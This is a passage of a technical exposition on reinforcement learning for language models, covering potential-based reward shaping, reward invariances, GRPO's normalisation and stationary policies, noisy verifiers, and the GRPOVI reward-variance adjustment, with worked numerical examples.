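F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the bicycle example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving back now costs an extra 3, so a round trip again loses 2.

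To see why such bonuses never change the best policy, let Q(s,a) be the highest expected total reward the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s. If R is the immediate reward, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

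This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof needed a strong assumption about how actions move the agent between states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) established a similar result under weaker assumptions.

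For a language model, the state is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and each action adds a token. Let γ be 1 and let the potential be zero once the response is finished. If the response has three tokens, its shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(x,y₁) − Φ(x)] + [Φ(x,y₁,y₂) − Φ(x,y₁)] + [0 − Φ(x,y₁,y₂)] = −Φ(x)

The intermediate terms cancel for a response of any length, so potential-based shaping adds a total that depends on the prompt but not on the response. This prompt-only shift preserves the optimum with or without a KL penalty, and it cannot raise the variance of the total reward.

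The potential can still affect how training assigns credit within a response. Suppose Φ estimates the final reward from the text so far. It starts at 0.55, rises to 0.7 after a good first sentence and falls to 0.3 after a mistake in the second. The third sentence completes the response, which earns a reward of 0.2. The shaped rewards for the three sentences are 0.15, −0.4 and −0.1, so the mistake gets the largest penalty. Their sum is −0.35, which is the final reward minus the potential of the prompt.

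Many policy-gradient algorithms weight each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. With shaping, this sum is the final reward minus the potential of the text before the token. That potential does not depend on the token itself, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged but can reduce its noise. Shaping has no effect in standard GRPO if the algorithm first adds up each response's rewards. It then adds the same −Φ(x) to every total in the group, and GRPO removes this term when it subtracts the group mean.

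The condition at the end of the response is easy to violate. If developers use a model's scores for partial answers as the potential and keep its score for the finished answer, the total shaping reward becomes Φ(x,y) − Φ(x). The first term differs between responses, so it can raise the variance, and it changes the KL-regularised optimum just as adding the model's score to the reward would.

A good potential approximates the highest total reward the agent can still expect from each state. Klassen points out that an exact match would make the optimal value of every state zero, which would make learning easy. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 in a grid world where moves go in the intended direction about 80% of the time and every step gives a reward of -1. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved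 that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from Q-values based on the potential. Shaping with a good potential therefore starts the learner closer to the same optimum.

### A catalogue of harmless changes

The results for shifts, scaling and shaping fit into a broader classification by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* examines how much a reward can change before the things that depend on it change. Its setting has many steps, and an action can have several possible outcomes. The table lists three of the paper's results and what each means for responses to one prompt. It leaves out changes to rewards that the agent can never receive.

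| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it | For responses to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same responses at the top |
| The optimal policy with an entropy bonus of fixed strength | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average | A prompt-only shift |
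| Preferences between gambles over whole sequences of events | Scaling by a positive number, and shaping with an equal potential in all starting states | Scaling by a positive number, plus a shift |

The second row concerns a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and not a KL penalty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer study of the same questions, likewise leave other kinds of regularisation for future work. For a single prompt, it is easy to convert one into the other. Writing H(π) for the entropy of the policy,

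E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus with β log π_ref(y) added to the reward. This term is the same for r and r′, so it cancels from their difference, and the second row agrees with the invariance result for RLHF.

Adding zero-mean random noise to each response's reward spreads out the scores without changing the optimum, because every response's average reward stays the same. But the policy learns from differences between those averages, which the noise doesn't increase. The noise only makes the gradient estimates less reliable.

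Squaring and similar changes are even less safe when the agent collects rewards over several steps. Skalse and colleagues note that changes which preserve the order of the individual rewards can still alter the optimal policy. Two steps worth 0.6 each add up to more than steps worth 1.0 and 0.1, but after squaring they add up to less. Developers who want to adjust sentence-level rewards at β = 0 can avoid this by adding them up first and adjusting the total.

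The third row matters for training that stops early. Skalse and colleagues observe that developers often use reinforcement learning algorithms with no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the best one. For one prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over responses, and policies are ranked by expected reward. If the responses have at least three different rewards, only shifting and scaling by a positive number preserve the order of all policies. Any other adjustment that preserves the order of the responses gives some worse policy a higher expected reward than a better one, even when β is zero and the best response stays the same.

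Squaring the rewards of the four responses in the running example can change which of two policies scores higher. A policy that always gives the response worth 0.6 has a higher expected reward than one that gives the responses worth 0.9 and 0.2 half the time each, which averages 0.55. After squaring, the first policy scores 0.36 and the second 0.425, so developers who choose a checkpoint by its adjusted reward would pick the second.

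## GRPO's division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any change in the rewards' scale. Moving the running example's rewards ten times closer to their mean makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay at 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 and the update is the same.

In any group with unequal rewards, the squared advantages add up to the group size. An adjustment can therefore change the relative advantages within a group, but not their overall size. Squaring the example's rewards gives advantages of 1.58, −0.02, −0.41 and −1.15, so the second-best response's advantage changes from slightly positive to slightly negative.

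GRPO would therefore have undone the flattening in Razin and colleagues' experiment, which used RLOO. The flattened prompts would have had the same advantages as before, apart from the effect of the small constant usually added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

Under the RLHF objective, multiplying the reward alone changes the KL-regularised optimum, but multiplying the reward and β by the same number does not. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor in the reward but not in β. Multiplying the reward alone therefore has no effect, and multiplying both by a number greater than 1 strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

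The division also magnifies noise on prompts with low reward variance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the gradient estimate's error that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

The division cancels a change of scale only if the change applies to the whole reward. Developers often add several rewards together, and the one with the largest variance then dominates the sum. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output scored 0.99 for readability although it was in easy English instead of Japanese.

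Their remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. Readability then rose only to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's. Raising the variance of one reward no longer gives it more influence, but the method also optimizes a different objective from the original sum.

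### The policies at which GRPO stops changing

Vojnovic and Yun derived an equation for GRPO's stationary policies, leaving out the clipping rule. Let Ā(y) be the average advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from the current policy. At a stationary policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective, so the marginal gain has to be the same for every response:

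Ā(y) − β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) = constant

The constant is zero, because advantages in a group add up to zero and the penalty term also averages to zero under π. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − Ā(y)/β)

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies π_ref(y) by an exponential function of the reward. GRPO converges to a different policy, partly because of its advantages and partly because of its penalty.

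GRPO estimates the penalty for each sampled response as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The average of this estimate over responses from π is KL(π‖π_ref). However, GRPO differentiates the estimate while holding the samples fixed, which doesn't give the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy, this gradient equals that of KL(π_ref‖π).

This penalty strongly resists making a response much less likely than under the reference policy, but only weakly resists making one much more likely. The term β(1 − π_ref/π) stays below β however far a response's probability rises, so a policy can be stationary only if every response's average advantage is below β.

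Ā(y) measures different things at different group sizes. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward has an advantage of 1 and the other has −1, however large the gap between them. Ā(y) is then the probability that another response from the policy has a lower reward than y, minus the probability that it has a higher one. Vojnovic and Yun point out that Nash learning from human feedback, a method in which a policy learns to win comparisons against itself, uses essentially the same measure.

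With groups of two, a strictly order-preserving adjustment therefore changes neither the updates nor the stationary policy, even with a KL penalty. This also holds for random rewards, because the adjustment never changes which of two scores is higher. But GRPO then favours responses that more often get the higher score, which may not be those with the highest average reward. For example, a response that always scores 0.6 and one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise each outscore the other half the time, although their averages are 0.6 and 0.5.

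In very large groups, the group's mean and standard deviation approach the mean V and standard deviation σ of the reward under the current policy. The equation becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − V)/(βσ))

so the effective penalty strength is βσ. It differs from prompt to prompt, and it falls as the policy concentrates on one response, because σ then shrinks.

Solving these equations for the running example, with β = 0.25 and four responses equally likely under the reference policy, gives the following probabilities.

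| Reward | KL-regularised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.639 | 0.826 | 0.963 |
| 0.6 | 0.193 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.007 |

Squaring the rewards raises the best response's probability in the KL-regularised optimum from 0.639 to 0.759. Squaring them doesn't change GRPO's stationary policy for groups of two, and for very large groups it raises the best response's probability only from 0.963 to 0.965.

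The KL-regularised optimum and GRPO's stationary policy can be much further apart. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 1%, and its reward is higher by 0.1. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the KL-regularised optimum gives the better answer a probability of 11%. Vojnovic and Yun's formulas for two answers put it at 96% under GRPO with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups. If the reward gap is only 0.001, the probability under the KL-regularised optimum falls to about 1%, but GRPO's stationary policies do not change, so a tiny and possibly mistaken difference in reward can determine which answer the policy gives.

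Experiments confirm that the division can change where training ends. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one setting with groups of four, theory predicts that the probability of one answer settles at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. With groups of eight, the predictions were 0.792 without the division and 0.713 with it, and the trained model reached 0.717.

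### Restoring the RLHF optimum

Vojnovic and Yun identify two changes that together make GRPO optimize the RLHF objective. One is to multiply each response's KL penalty by the importance weight π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. The weight equals 1 when the responses are sampled, but differentiating it supplies the part of the KL gradient that GRPO leaves out. The other is to stop dividing the rewards by the standard deviation after subtracting the group mean.

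Correcting only the penalty leaves a policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(Ā(y)/β), which still depends on normalised advantages. For two answers and large groups, more than one policy may satisfy this condition. Removing the division by the standard deviation as well gives the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, except that the group mean includes the response itself. With groups of size G, this multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 1/G, so the effective β is twice the stated value in groups of two and 1.6% higher in groups of 64.

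A popular variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, along with a normalisation for response length. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, while subtracting the mean does not. The difference may not be visible in a short run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a model with about 1 billion parameters for 80 steps on school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy and two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, so the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs was about as large as the gap between the methods.

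Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, took a different approach. Despite the similar name, their method (Group Variance Policy Optimization) is unrelated to GRPOVI. It starts from the fact that the optimal policy determines the reward up to a prompt-only shift. For each response, it computes an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and minimises the average of

[(implicit reward − group mean of implicit rewards) − (r(y) − group mean of rewards)]²

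GVPO subtracts the group means, which removes the unknown term β log Z. In theory, its loss is zero only if the implicit and actual rewards differ by the same amount for every response, which makes the policy exactly the KL-regularised optimum. This holds even if the responses come from another policy, provided that policy can produce every response that π_ref can. GVPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so an adjustment that widens the reward gaps changes its optimum just as it changes the RLHF optimum.

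In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace π_ref with the previous policy at every step, so the target keeps changing. When the reference policy is repeatedly reset like this, n completed steps are equivalent to one step with penalty strength β/n. Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove this for GVPO in *GVPO++* (2026). A long run therefore moves towards the unregularised optimum, and β mainly determines how quickly. This may explain why changing β made little difference in their experiments.

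After training on competition mathematics with GVPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 83.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 81.2% with Dr. GRPO and 80.0% with GRPO. A comparison over ten runs with a smaller model gave a narrower gap, 77.4% for GVPO against 76.3% for GRPO, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. These scores don't measure how close the models are to any theoretical optimum.

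### Right-or-wrong rewards

GRPO is especially common in training on mathematics and code, where a program checks each response and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected reward is then the success probability p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). In very large groups, the average update for a prompt is

∇p / √(p(1−p))

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, recognised this as the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. So GRPO without a KL penalty performs gradient ascent on the average of this function over the prompts, whereas an ordinary policy gradient does so on the average of p. Both functions increase with p, but the arcsine function is steepest when p is near 0 or 1, so GRPO gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

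Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups. The table compares the weights this formula puts on ∇p for a prompt the model solves half the time and one it solves 5% of the time.

| Method | Function it climbs | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of two | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | between p and the arcsine | 1.86 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
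| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 4.59 | 2.29 |
| Dividing by the variance instead | log(p/(1−p)) | 4 | 21.1 | 5.26 |
| Training only on correct responses | log p | 2 | 20 | 10 |

The last three rows assume very large groups. With groups of eight, the extra weight on the hard prompt is modest, because at a success rate of 5%, 66% of the groups contain no correct response and so give no update. With groups of two, the division doubles every nonzero advantage.

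Even with the higher weight, a hard prompt can get a smaller update than a prompt of medium difficulty. For a tabular policy with one correct response, the derivative of the success rate p with respect to that response's parameter is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), changes the updates to 0.5 and 0.22, which reduces the ratio between them from about 5.3 to 2.3.

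With a single prompt and no KL penalty, the choice of function cannot change the optimum, because any increasing function of p is highest where p is highest. Davis and Recht point out that it also cannot change the optimum for many prompts if the network can solve all of them at once. It can change the optimum when a higher success rate on one prompt means a lower one on another. Suppose one setting of the parameters solves a hard prompt 5% of the time and an easier one 50% of the time, while another setting solves them 15% and 38% of the time. The first has the higher average success rate (27.5% against 26.5%), but the second has the higher average of 2 arcsin √p (1.06 against 1.01).

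With a KL penalty, the choice of function matters even for one prompt, because training balances the gain from raising p against the larger penalty, and the arcsine changes that gain.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They compare the dispute to the one between two standard loss functions for classification, which usually give similar results with enough data.

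GRPO can keep the division without changing the prompts' weights. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a version that samples each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides the update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so the average update points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. The true standard deviations are unknown, so the practical version uses a running estimate for each prompt, and the cancellation is only approximate.

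### When the checker makes mistakes

Automatic checkers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such mistakes only slow GRPO down or also change where it ends. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a correct response, and FPR the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. Their difference is J = TPR − FPR. For one prompt, with no KL penalty and small steps, the success probability changes at a rate of

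dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · [p(1−p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The factor J/σ is the difference between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses. One factor p(1−p) comes from the gradient of the softmax function and the other from converting a change in the parameters into a change in probability.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, p rises towards 1. If it accepts incorrect ones more often, p falls towards 0, and if it accepts both equally often, p doesn't change systematically. The average reward is TPR for a correct response and FPR for an incorrect one, so a noisy checker with positive J only shifts and scales the average rewards, which preserves the unregularised optimum.

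Checker errors can slow training considerably. With a perfect checker, the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but if the checker rejects any correct responses, the rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. For a checker with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the paper's formulas imply that reaching a 1% error rate takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker, and reaching 0.01% takes about 21 times as long.

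To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and randomly flipped some of them. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
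|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The evidence for a common endpoint is much weaker, because the runs with positive J ended at different accuracies and were too short to show whether those accuracies would converge. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this.

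The two settings with J = 0.3 show why J alone does not determine the speed of learning. For a prompt with a success rate of 13%, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with false negatives only and 0.44 with false positives only. The equation therefore predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives, which fits their better result in the table. Late in training the order should reverse, because only false negatives slow the final convergence to a rate of 1/t.

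The theory also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any incorrect response. Real unit tests may accept the same faulty program every time, giving it a reward of 1. No correct program can score higher, so the reward gives GRPO no basis for making the faulty program less likely, even if J is positive on average.

A KL penalty changes the answer to the paper's question, because checker noise then affects the policy training converges to as well as the speed. When J is positive, training settles at a success probability between the reference policy's and 1, at a point that depends on J. The KL-regularised optimum also lies in this range and depends on J, since it multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). At β = 0.25 and a reference success rate of 50%, the optimum is correct 98% of the time with a perfect checker (J = 1) but only 77% of the time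 when J is 0.3.

### Which correct response wins

A prompt often has many correct responses, all with a reward of 1. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the same however the policy divides probability among them, so the division depends on the training process. Rad and colleagues proved that in their model, the correct response with the highest initial probability ends up with all of the probability.

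This is because the policy produces that response more often. Two correct responses have the same advantage, so in a tabular policy the more probable one gets the larger update, and the gap between their probabilities grows.

Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 30% and 20% for two correct responses and 50% for an incorrect one. The first response has 60% of the total probability of a correct response. According to the paper's equations, this share grows to 83% once the policy is correct 99% of the time, and to 97% once it is correct 99.99% of the time.

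Dividing by the standard deviation does not cause this concentration. For one prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, it multiplies the average update by a positive number that depends only on p. With small steps, GRPO therefore follows the same path with or without the division, but at a different speed. The same is true for a noisy checker with positive J, as long as its error rate is the same for all correct responses and the same for all incorrect ones, even if the two rates differ.

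The result does depend on how the algorithm turns advantages into a new policy. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO with an update that multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal advantages by the same factor. The ratio between the probabilities of correct responses then stays the same, although nothing restores it if random sampling changes it. Rad and colleagues obtain the same kind of update when each step includes a KL penalty towards the previous policy. A neural network that shares parameters between responses need not behave like either model.

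Sampling noise can also start the concentration. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a small simulation in which a policy chose between tokens, three of which were correct. GRPO eventually put nearly all the probability on one of the three, even when they started with equal probabilities. The policy remained highly accurate throughout, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

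With a small KL penalty, by contrast, the optimum is close to the reference policy restricted to correct responses. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this restricted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy that is always correct. In the example, the restricted policy would give the two correct responses 60% and 40%, the same ratio as at the start. GRPO's own penalty also preserves the ratio at a stationary policy, because responses with equal rewards have the same Ā(y) in Vojnovic and Yun's equation.

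The β needed to reach a given accuracy depends on the prompt. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. With a single β, the optimal policy's accuracy therefore varies with the reference policy's success rate on each prompt.

### When the network cannot represent the target

The restricted reference policy may be out of reach for a language model, which has to spread its probability over many correct responses while avoiding all incorrect ones. It is much easier to learn one correct response by heart. Dymetman argues that lowering β can then make a policy with very little variety the best one available. For any two policies, the difference in the objective is

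difference in success probability − β · difference in KL divergence

When β is small enough, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in KL divergence. If the network cannot be both varied and fully accurate, a fully accurate policy with less variety scores higher on the objective than a varied but less accurate one.

Dymetman demonstrated this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference policy succeeded about 35% of the time. The trained policy chose the last token based only on the middle one, so it could not always copy the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, it gave 97% to one of them.

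Other policies of the same restricted kind were much closer to the target. Total variation distance measures how much probability would have to move to turn one policy into another. Its value, measured from the target, was about 0.67 for the collapsed policy and 0.37 for the closest policy Dymetman found. But a closer policy could be much less accurate. Another policy, chosen to minimise a KL divergence from the target, was correct only 39% of the time.

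Collapse has a different cause in Dymetman's example than in Rad and colleagues' model. In their model, the varied policy scores just as well on the objective, but training happens to lead to a collapsed one. In Dymetman's example, the restricted network's optimum is itself collapsed, so a better optimiser would not help. Both causes may operate in a large language model. Dymetman also found that a policy able to represent the target could still collapse under gradient ascent when β was small. He presents the argument about restricted networks as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

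## How GRPOVI adjusts rewards with the initial policy's probabilities

Razin and colleagues left open how best to raise reward variance. Multiplying all rewards by a constant can raise it, but they warned that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from samples may be mostly noise, which multiplication also amplifies. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards this way did not change the trends. GRPOVI (GRPO with reward variance increase) instead solves a small optimisation problem for each group.

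### The optimisation problem

Number the n responses in a group from best to worst, so that r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ. Let pᵢ be the probability of response i under the reference policy, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. GRPOVI replaces the rewards with the values v₁, …, vₙ that

maximise Σ pᵢvᵢ²

subject to Σ pᵢvᵢ = Σ pᵢrᵢ and M ≥ v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ ≥ m

The equation preserves the weighted mean. The inequalities keep every value between a lower bound m and an upper bound M, and prevent a worse response from getting a higher value than a better one, but allow ties. The weighted variance is Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)². Because the equation fixes the second term, maximizing the weighted sum of squares also maximizes the weighted variance.

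Maximising a sum of squares under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The maximum always lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow, but such a region can have a huge number of corners. Yang and colleagues proved that GRPOVI's region has few corners. At each one, the best k responses have the value M, the worst have the value m, and any in between share a single value α, which the weighted mean determines. A group of eight responses has at most 45 such combinations to check.

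A short argument shows why the middle cannot contain several values. Suppose at least two responses lie strictly between the bounds, and let i be the best of them and j the worst. Raise vᵢ by a small amount δ and lower vⱼ by δpᵢ/pⱼ. The weighted mean and the order stay the same, and the sum of squares changes by

2δpᵢ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + δ²pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/pⱼ)

This is positive even if vᵢ and vⱼ are equal, so the original values were not optimal. At the optimum, therefore, at most one response has a value strictly between the bounds, and all the others get either M or m.

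This makes the solution easy to compute by hand. With bounds of 0 and 1, giving a response a reward of 1 adds its probability to the weighted mean. Starting with the best, each response gets a reward of 1 until the next one would push the mean above its required value. That next response gets the remaining gap to that value divided by its probability, and all worse responses get 0.

In the running example, four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so the budget is 0.55. Giving each of the first two responses a reward of 1 uses 0.25 of the budget. The remaining 0.05 gives the third a reward of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and the fourth gets 0. This adjustment raises the reward variance from 0.0625 to 0.2075.

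### The one-pass search

Yang and colleagues find the same solution with a search that starts by giving every response the weighted mean. At each step, the algorithm tries moving the best response still in the middle to M and, separately, the worst one to m. For each move, it recalculates α, the value shared by the responses left in the middle, and rejects the move if α falls outside the bounds. It keeps the permitted move that gives the larger sum of squares, and stops when no permitted move is left. In the running example, the search takes three steps.

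| Step | Rewards | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the mean | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 |
| Move the fourth response to 0 | 0.733, 0.733, 0.733, 0 | 0.101 |
| Move the first response to 1 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.128 |
| Move the second response to 1 | 1, 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.2075 |

Once the responses are sorted, the search's running time grows in proportion to their number. In a simulation with 10,000 responses, the search took 1.06 seconds, while checking every corner took 1,659 seconds and gave the same result. Either method is fast enough for the small groups that GRPO normally uses.

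The search uses the original rewards only to rank the responses and calculate the weighted mean. If the example's rewards were ten times closer to their mean, GRPOVI would still turn them into 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. This restores a useful signal if the small gaps reflect real differences in quality, but if they are errors of the reward model, it magnifies them.

The constraints allow responses with equal rewards to have different rewards after adjustment. If all four responses had a reward of 0.55, the algorithm as written would still return 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, in whatever order the sorting left them. Standard GRPO would make no reward-driven update for such a group. Reward models rarely give exactly equal scores, but an implementation should handle ties separately.

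### Where the initial policy comes in

At each training step, GRPOVI samples a group from the current policy but calculates the probabilities pᵢ with the reference policy. It then adjusts the rewards, computes GRPO's advantages from the adjusted values and updates the policy as usual. Yang and colleagues chose the reference policy because Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns reward variance at the start of training. This adds little computation, since GRPO with a KL penalty already computes the reference policy's probabilities.

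The reference probabilities can change a response's reward completely. The table uses the same four original rewards with three different reference policies.

| Reference probabilities | Adjusted rewards | Weighted variance, before and after | GRPO's advantages after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.0625, 0.2075 | 0.99, 0.99, −0.77, −1.21 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.0544, 0.1584 | 1.41, 0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |
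| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 0.06 | 0.0544, 0.1867 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The response with an original reward of 0.5 gets an adjusted reward of 0.2, 0 or 1, depending on the reference policy. GRPO makes this response less likely in the first two cases and more likely in the third.

GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation without the weights pᵢ. In the second row, the weighted mean stays at 0.76, as the constraint requires, but the unweighted mean falls from 0.55 to 0.4.

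Reference probabilities are likely to be far more unequal in a real language model. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less likely. One response, often a short or predictable one, can then have nearly all of the group's weight, which makes the weighted mean almost equal to that response's reward. With bounds of 0 and 1, GRPOVI then sets the reward of every better response to 1 and of every worse one to 0, and leaves the dominant response's reward almost unchanged.

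If the response worth 0.5 in the example has nearly all of the group's probability, the adjusted rewards are close to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. They are close to 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 if the best response has it, and close to 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 if the worst one does. Responses better than the most probable one thus get rewards near 1, while worse ones get rewards near 0. A difference of a few tokens in length can determine which response is most probable.

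A response's adjusted reward also depends on the other responses in the group. If the probabilities are equal again and a response with a reward of 0.3 replaces the one with a reward of 0.9, the weighted mean falls to 0.4. But the response with a reward of 0.5 now ranks second instead of third, so its adjusted reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that subtracting the group mean changes the objective when a response can affect the rewards of others in its group. GRPO then also favours responses that lower those rewards, even without dividing by the standard deviation. The paper does not discuss GRPOVI, but its definition of a group-dependent reward covers GRPOVI's adjusted rewards.

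### Does the variance provably rise?

The claim is correct for a single group. If the original rewards lie within the bounds, they satisfy all the constraints, so the solution's weighted variance is at least as high as theirs. It is strictly higher unless the original rewards were already optimal.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to the variance over all possible responses under the initial policy. If the adjustment changes only the rewards of the sampled responses, and these have a total probability q under π_ref, the variance over all responses rises by q times the rise within the group. This increase can be extremely small. For eight different 100-token responses in which each token has a probability of one half, q is less than 10⁻²⁹.

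The same response can receive different rewards in different groups, so there is no single adjusted reward function whose variance the proof could apply to. These small increases therefore do not simply add up as training adjusts many groups.

The proof also doesn't cover the unweighted variance that GRPO uses. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and the reference policy gives the first three a weight of 1% each and the last one 97%. The adjusted rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.04. The weighted variance rises from 0.015 to 0.027, but the unweighted variance falls from 0.181 to 0.173. The adjustment also gives the response that had a reward of 0.1 the same reward as the two good ones.

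### Does higher variance make GRPO faster?

Yang and colleagues use Razin and colleagues' theorem to infer that training is faster, but the theorem gives only a minimum training time. It also assumes that each response has a fixed reward, which is not the case in GRPOVI.

A more basic problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change in the overall spread. Widening the bounds in the running example from 0 and 1 to −1 and 2 changes the adjusted rewards from 1, 1, 0.2 and 0 to 2, 2, −0.8 and −1. Their variance rises about tenfold, from 0.2075 to 2.11, but the advantages change only from 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21 to 1.00, 1.00, −0.93 and −1.07. With groups of two, GRPOVI has no effect unless the two rewards are equal.

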